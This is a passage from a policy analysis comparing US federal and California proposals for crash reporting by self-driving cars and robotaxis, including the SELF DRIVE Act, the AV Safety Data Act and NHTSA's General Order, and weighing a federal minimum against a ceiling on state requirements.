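| Minor crashes | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000 or an exception applies | No report | The order |
| Engagement window | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | Equal |
| Deadline for serious crashes | Five days after notice | 30 days after the crash or ten days after notice, whichever is later | The order |
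| Details | A detailed form, including the software version | A shorter list, which NHTSA could extend | The order, unless NHTSA extends the list |
| Updates | Required for nine fields | None in the bill | The order |
| Mileage | None | Every quarter, for five years | The Act |
| Access for states | No right to confidential material | Timely access, under federal confidentiality rules | The Act |
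| Duration | Until April 2028, unless renewed | Permanent, apart from mileage | The Act |

The largest loss would be reports of minor crashes, because the bill would end all monthly reports of less serious crashes. In *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA expects 2,615 of these a year, or 48% of the 5,425 reports it expects on self-driving car crashes. They include crashes in which a robotaxi drives into a parked car or a fence, which are often the robotaxi's fault. By NHTSA's estimates, companies would save a total of about $660,000 a year.

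The bill would also give companies more time to report. If a robotaxi injured a cyclist, for example, the company would have 30 days to report the crash after learning of it, instead of the five allowed under the order. NHTSA accepted in 2025 that it could wait five days instead of one. But it still warns that without a report in five days there is a "heightened risk that valuable information could be lost", so it would presumably object to waiting 30.

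The bill also doesn't define "crash" or "notice". When NHTSA writes the new rule, it could keep the order's broad definitions, but companies have been asking it to narrow both since 2021 and could ask again.

The bill would also exempt some crashes from reporting, perhaps unintentionally. It says the General Order would no longer apply to an "ADS-equipped vehicle", meaning any vehicle that has an automated driving system, whether or not it is on. If a car with a Level 3 system for motorways and Level 2 assistance for other roads killed a pedestrian while the Level 2 system was steering, the order would not apply because the car has a Level 3 system, and the repository would not cover the crash because that system was off. The manufacturer would have to report this crash today. Few cars on American roads have a Level 3 system, but more crashes would be exempt if carmakers sold more of them.

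Moving the reports to a new section of the law could also weaken the penalties for lying. The TREAD Act's 15-year maximum prison sentence applies to reports under section 30166, which is the basis for the General Order. The bill would put the repository in a new section, 30131, and extend civil penalties to that section, but it doesn't mention the prison sentence. Prosecutors could still use general laws against false records, as they did with Cruise.

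The Center for Auto Safety is therefore right about crash reports, because companies would report fewer crashes, later, and possibly in less detail. But the bill would also bring some improvements that the Center overlooks. A start-up would have to report its crashes even before NHTSA added it to a list, and NHTSA could no longer narrow the list of serious crashes by amending an order. Researchers could use the mileage data to calculate every company's national crash rate, but not its rate in each city, because the bill requires only total mileage from each manufacturer.

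The mileage requirement would end five years after NHTSA issued the rule, "except as provided in paragraph (2)", but the bill has no such paragraph. Sidley described the January draft as requiring mileage reports for at least five years, so the missing paragraph may have allowed NHTSA to extend the period.

#### What states could no longer ask for

Any state requirement that manufacturers report "information about a covered crash" (one serious enough for the repository) would have to be identical to the federal requirement. States would still control traffic law, vehicle registration, insurance and congestion.

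California could therefore still make Waymo report a $300 scrape, because the repository wouldn't cover it. But if a Waymo killed someone, the state could ask only for the information the federal rule already required.

The ban may also cover more than routine reports. In October 2023, the California DMV needed to know what a Cruise car had done to the pedestrian it dragged. That would count as a covered crash under this bill, so the DMV might have had no power to make Cruise describe it in more detail than the federal form requires. The DMV could have checked the repository, but Cruise's written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging for a month.

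States would probably keep some power over cars already on the road. Sidley notes that the ban on state restrictions covers making, selling and importing vehicles, which may leave states free to revoke an operating license. The DMV could then still order Waymo off the freeways, but might have less information to base that decision on.

The bill could also limit the public's access to crash information. California has published companies' crash reports since 2015. Under the bill, anything the state received from the repository would be subject to federal confidentiality rules and exempt from disclosure. NHTSA would have to publish the repository's data, but a company could still ask the agency to withhold the summary of a crash.

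The bill doesn't appear to delay the ban on state reports until the repository is working. The General Order would stay in force in the meantime, so NHTSA would still receive reports, but states could stop receiving them before they had access to the repository.

### The AV Safety Data Act

Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced the AV Safety Data Act in the House in July 2025, and Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced it in the Senate on January 29, 2026. The bill would direct NHTSA to require companies to report vehicle miles traveled, unplanned stoppages, and injuries to human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Companies would report mileage monthly, and NHTSA would publish the data in a machine-readable format.

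This would fill two of the largest gaps in the federal data. Researchers could use monthly mileage to see within weeks whether a fleet's crash rate had risen after a software update, whereas the SELF DRIVE Act's quarterly totals might hide a short increase. NHTSA would also learn about robotaxis that block roads without hitting anything. The usefulness of the stoppage reports would depend largely on the definition of an unplanned stoppage. Companies would have to send thousands of useless reports if it covered every unexpected pause of a few seconds, but a definition limited to cars that needed rescuing would miss most of the stops Waymo's cars made in San Francisco's December 2025 power cut.

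Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety supports the bill, citing robotaxis that had passed stopped school buses, entered crime scenes and blocked major roads. The Transport Workers Union, whose president, John Samuelsen, called autonomous vehicles "the greatest threat to safety on our public roads", also supports it. His claim is hard to reconcile with IIHS's finding that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do. The union also has an interest in slowing down robotaxis, since its members include bus drivers. But the bill would only require data, which could contradict Samuelsen's claim.

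Robotaxi operators would have little trouble supplying the mileage, since California already requires it.

### NHTSA's planned rule

NHTSA could standardise some reporting without Congress by turning the General Order into a regulation. It originally planned to propose this in November 2025, according to the Mondaq legal news article *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. In May 2026, NHTSA was still planning the rule (RIN 2127-AM63). Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department's July list of planned rules included it, and says the rule would "largely codify" the order.

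A regulation would be harder to weaken than an order. Before cutting back a regulation, NHTSA would normally have to consult the public, and a court could reject a poor explanation for the change. A regulation also wouldn't expire after three years. Carmakers also have reason to want a formal rulemaking, because it would let them ask again for a five-second engagement window and an end to Level 2 reports.

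The word "largely" could therefore matter a lot. An executive order also directs agencies to identify ten regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset new costs. NHTSA could argue that making an existing duty permanent adds no cost, but a new requirement to report mileage would be harder to justify. The order therefore gives NHTSA a reason to make the rule narrow even if no company asks it to.

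### AV STEP

In the last weeks of the Biden administration, NHTSA (2024) proposed a voluntary program called AV STEP, short for the ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program. Independent assessors would have examined the safety work of companies that joined. These companies would also have reported to NHTSA at regular intervals and after certain events, in addition to their duties under the General Order. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026.

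A weakness of the program was that the companies with the most to hide could have stayed out. As an incentive to join, it would have offered another route to permission for vehicles that don't meet the federal standards. That incentive is weaker now because NHTSA has made ordinary exemptions easier to get. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that in 2026 NHTSA allowed the commercial use of robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals for the first time.

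The program never began, so the public lost no existing reports when it was withdrawn. But it was the only one of these federal plans known to include outside assessment of companies' safety claims.

### Driverless trucks and the highway bill

Every few years, Congress has to renew the main federal law that funds roads and public transport, and members often try to attach other measures to it. In May 2026, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee introduced the BUILD America 250 Act. It would authorize $580 billion over five years, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026), and it includes provisions on driverless trucks.

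A separate agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, regulates truck companies on matters such as drivers' working hours and roadside inspections. Its rules assume that somebody is in the cab. The agency is drafting rules on operating, inspecting and repairing driverless trucks, according to *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026).

The General Order already covers driverless trucks because it applies to self-driving vehicles of any size. The SELF DRIVE Act would move crash reports for both driverless trucks and robotaxis to the repository. A truck company that wanted lighter crash reporting would therefore gain more from that Act than from new rules on drivers' hours.

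### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 the California legislature passed AB 3061, a bill by Assembly member Matt Haney of San Francisco. It would have required companies to report collisions, traffic violations and disengagements to the DMV. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. By then the DMV had published a draft revision of its own rules.

The DMV's 2026 rules achieved part of what AB 3061 proposed, including crash reports for commercial robotaxis. But the state did the opposite of what the bill proposed on disengagements, and it relies on police notices for traffic violations. AB 3061 would have made companies report violations that no officer saw, which might have included some of the occasions when Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes.

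An agency rule is also easier to change than a statute. If companies later persuade the DMV to stop requiring crash reports for commercial robotaxis, the DMV can make that change without a vote in the legislature.

### Two incidents under each proposal

Suppose a driverless robotaxi in San Francisco turns too sharply and hits a parked car, causing $4,000 of damage. Nobody is hurt, no air bag deploys and both cars can still be driven.

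A week later, a power cut switches off the traffic lights. Another robotaxi stops in the middle of a junction and holds up a fire engine for 12 minutes, then drives away by itself. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that power cuts and traffic jams on July 4 have already led the city to take its complaints about robotaxis to Washington.

| Measure | Would the company report the parked car? | Would it report the blocked junction? |
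|---|---|---|
| General Order (current) | Yes, by the 15th of the next month | No |
| SELF DRIVE Act | No, but states could require a report | No, but states could require a report |
| AV Safety Data Act | Yes, if the General Order stays in force | Yes, if it counts as an unplanned stoppage |
| NHTSA's planned rule | Yes, if it copies the order | No, if it copies the order |
| AV STEP (withdrawn) | Yes, under the General Order | Unclear, and only if the company had joined |
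| Highway bill's truck provisions | No, because a robotaxi isn't a truck | No, for the same reason |
| AB 3061 (vetoed) | Yes, to the California DMV | Only if it counted as a violation or disengagement |

The AV Safety Data Act is the only pending federal proposal likely to lead to a report of the blocked junction, which firefighters would probably consider the more serious of the two incidents.

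### Should a federal standard be a minimum or a ceiling?

Nearly everyone involved wants a national reporting standard, but they disagree about whether states should be able to require more. A federal minimum would let California add reports of stranded cars or shorten a deadline, whereas a standard that is also a maximum would require companies to give every state the same information and no more.

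In testimony to the Senate in February 2026, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association asked Congress to replace differing state requirements with a federal framework. A federal minimum alone would not achieve this, since states could still add their own requirements.

Safety groups mostly want more reporting than the General Order requires. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wants Congress to expand the federal data, and the Center for Auto Safety objects to replacing the order with something weaker.

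According to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*, the association of state transportation departments agrees with the industry that vehicle safety should remain a "federal obligation", but wants state and local governments to be the "primary authorities" on the rules of the road. This division doesn't settle who should get crash reports, because a crash can be evidence of both a design fault and a traffic violation. If a robotaxi runs a red light and hits a bus, NHTSA needs the report to find out why the software failed, and the state needs it to decide whether to restrict the fleet.

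The Trump administration's national strategy for automated vehicles, published in September 2026, keeps federal crash reporting in force and leaves the division between federal and state authority unchanged, according to Fischer. The administration did not use the strategy to seek a federal limit on what states can require companies to report. But it is working toward a federal performance standard, which Holland & Knight describes as an attempt to replace the patchwork of state rules with one national framework. Such a standard probably wouldn't override state reporting rules, so companies that want a limit on those rules still need Congress to pass one.

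#### The case for a ceiling

A robotaxi company that operates in ten states could face a different form, deadline and definition of a crash in each. These differences also make the data hard to compare, as the CPUC's higher crash counts show. A single national form would avoid these problems and would especially help small companies, which have fewer lawyers to keep track of each state's rules.

Duplicate reports would cost very little for an industry that runs thousands of robotaxis. NHTSA values the work on one report at about $253 and expects 2,810 reports of serious self-driving car crashes a year. If companies had to write a second, completely separate report to a state for each of these, they would spend about $710,000 a year in total, or roughly $10,600 for each of the 67 companies NHTSA expects to report. This excludes the cost of keeping up with changes in state law.

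#### The case for a minimum

States have often acted before the federal government. California began collecting crash reports from companies in 2014, seven years before NHTSA. It now also collects mileage and reports of stranded cars, which NHTSA does not. NHTSA can see whether these data prove useful in one state before requiring them nationwide.

A federal minimum also makes capture harder. Under a federal ceiling, a company that persuades NHTSA or Congress to drop a requirement removes it in every state. When NHTSA stopped collecting reports of some minor crashes in 2025, a state could still ask for them. Companies can influence states too, as Google did with Nevada's rules and GM did with Michigan's law. But under a federal minimum, a company that captures one state can't push reporting there below the national level.

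The argument for a federal minimum is stronger, provided that states use the federal definitions and form wherever they ask for the same information. California's 2026 rules already do this for crashes. A company would send the same form to both governments and add any further information a particular state required, which would remove most of the duplication.

Strangely, the SELF DRIVE Act limits the detail states can require about the most serious crashes, where they need it most, but lets each state set its own reporting rules for minor ones.

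### Safeguards against undue influence

A law that standardises reporting could also make it harder for companies to weaken the rules or hide what the reports contain. Independent investigation, published drafting records and limits on confidentiality would each address a different part of this problem.

#### Independent investigation

NHTSA has refused to have companies' reports verified before filing, but Congress could require it to check a sample afterwards. If NHTSA checked one in 20 of the serious self-driving car crashes it expects each year, it would check about 140, or fewer than three a week.

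A random sample would probably have missed Cruise's first report. The law could therefore also require a check whenever a robotaxi seriously injures someone outside the vehicle. An investigator comparing Cruise's video with its written report would have noticed within minutes that the report left out the dragging.

Congress could go further and give the most serious cases to a separate body, as Britain plans to do with its new inspectors. This would help if NHTSA came under pressure, because officials who had allowed a fleet to expand would not be the only ones judging its crashes. But it would cost more than an audit and could duplicate NHTSA's investigations.

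#### Published drafting records

An agency or committee could publish the text that outsiders suggested and a list of the meetings it held while drafting. Transparency campaigners in Europe call this a legislative footprint. Such a record would have shown which of David Estrada's suggestions Nevada accepted in 2011, and whether anybody asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 tow-away reports in 2025.

NHTSA's planned rule would produce some of this record automatically, because the agency would have to publish the proposal and would normally publish the comments. Bills are harder to trace because the federal Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress. If a company sends a committee a draft clause, the public may never see it unless the committee publishes it, either voluntarily or under a new rule.

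Technical standards need the same openness. The SELF DRIVE Act takes its definitions from SAE International. NHTSA's work on a performance standard includes a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE affiliate, according to Holland & Knight. Engineers from the companies are the obvious people to help with this work, so outsiders should be able to see who attended the meetings and which wording each person proposed.

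These records wouldn't include a phone call that nobody wrote down, and a company might put its request through a trade association or a friendly legislator. But a researcher could compare the text a company submitted with the text that became law, which is often impossible now.

#### Limits on confidentiality

The SELF DRIVE Act would keep NHTSA's confidentiality procedure, so a company could still ask the agency to withhold its whole account of a crash. A better law would list facts that can never be confidential, such as where the crash happened, what the vehicle did, and whether software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving.

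This would have prevented Tesla from hiding its remote operators' part in two crashes until May 2026. It would also make mileage data more useful, because a crash rate shows that something is wrong with a fleet, but people outside the company need the crash narratives to work out what.

### Where the measures stood in December 2026

None of these measures had taken effect by early December 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act and the AV Safety Data Act were still bills, and both will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them, but the committees would have to start again. The SELF DRIVE Act would need new dates in either case, because its deadline for the Transportation Department to issue the repository rule was September 30, 2026.

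NHTSA does not appear to have published a proposal for its permanent rule, more than a year after it first planned to. Souweidane (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, writes that Congress's options include changing the reporting requirements, scaling back federal requirements, and leaving things as they are, which it has done so far.

The highway bill also stalled. Sidley had suggested in January that Congress might add the SELF DRIVE Act to it, but in July the House transportation committee's chairman, Sam Graves, said the highway bill would not reach the House floor until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). The existing highway law was due to expire on September 30.

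Congress extended the existing law to December 11, which avoided a shutdown of road and transit programs but did not enact the new highway bill or its truck provisions. The Senate approved the extension 90 to 6 on August 8 and the House 370 to 48 on September 1, according to the public transport association APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026).

In November, Transportation for America's *TELL CONGRESS* (2026) asked for signatures on a letter urging Congress to abandon the BUILD America 250 Act and start again. Wood's *Division J Coalition Urges Congress to Restore Guaranteed Transportation Funding* (2026) reports that transport groups were still lobbying over an "upcoming" multiyear bill on December 2, with nine days of the extension left.
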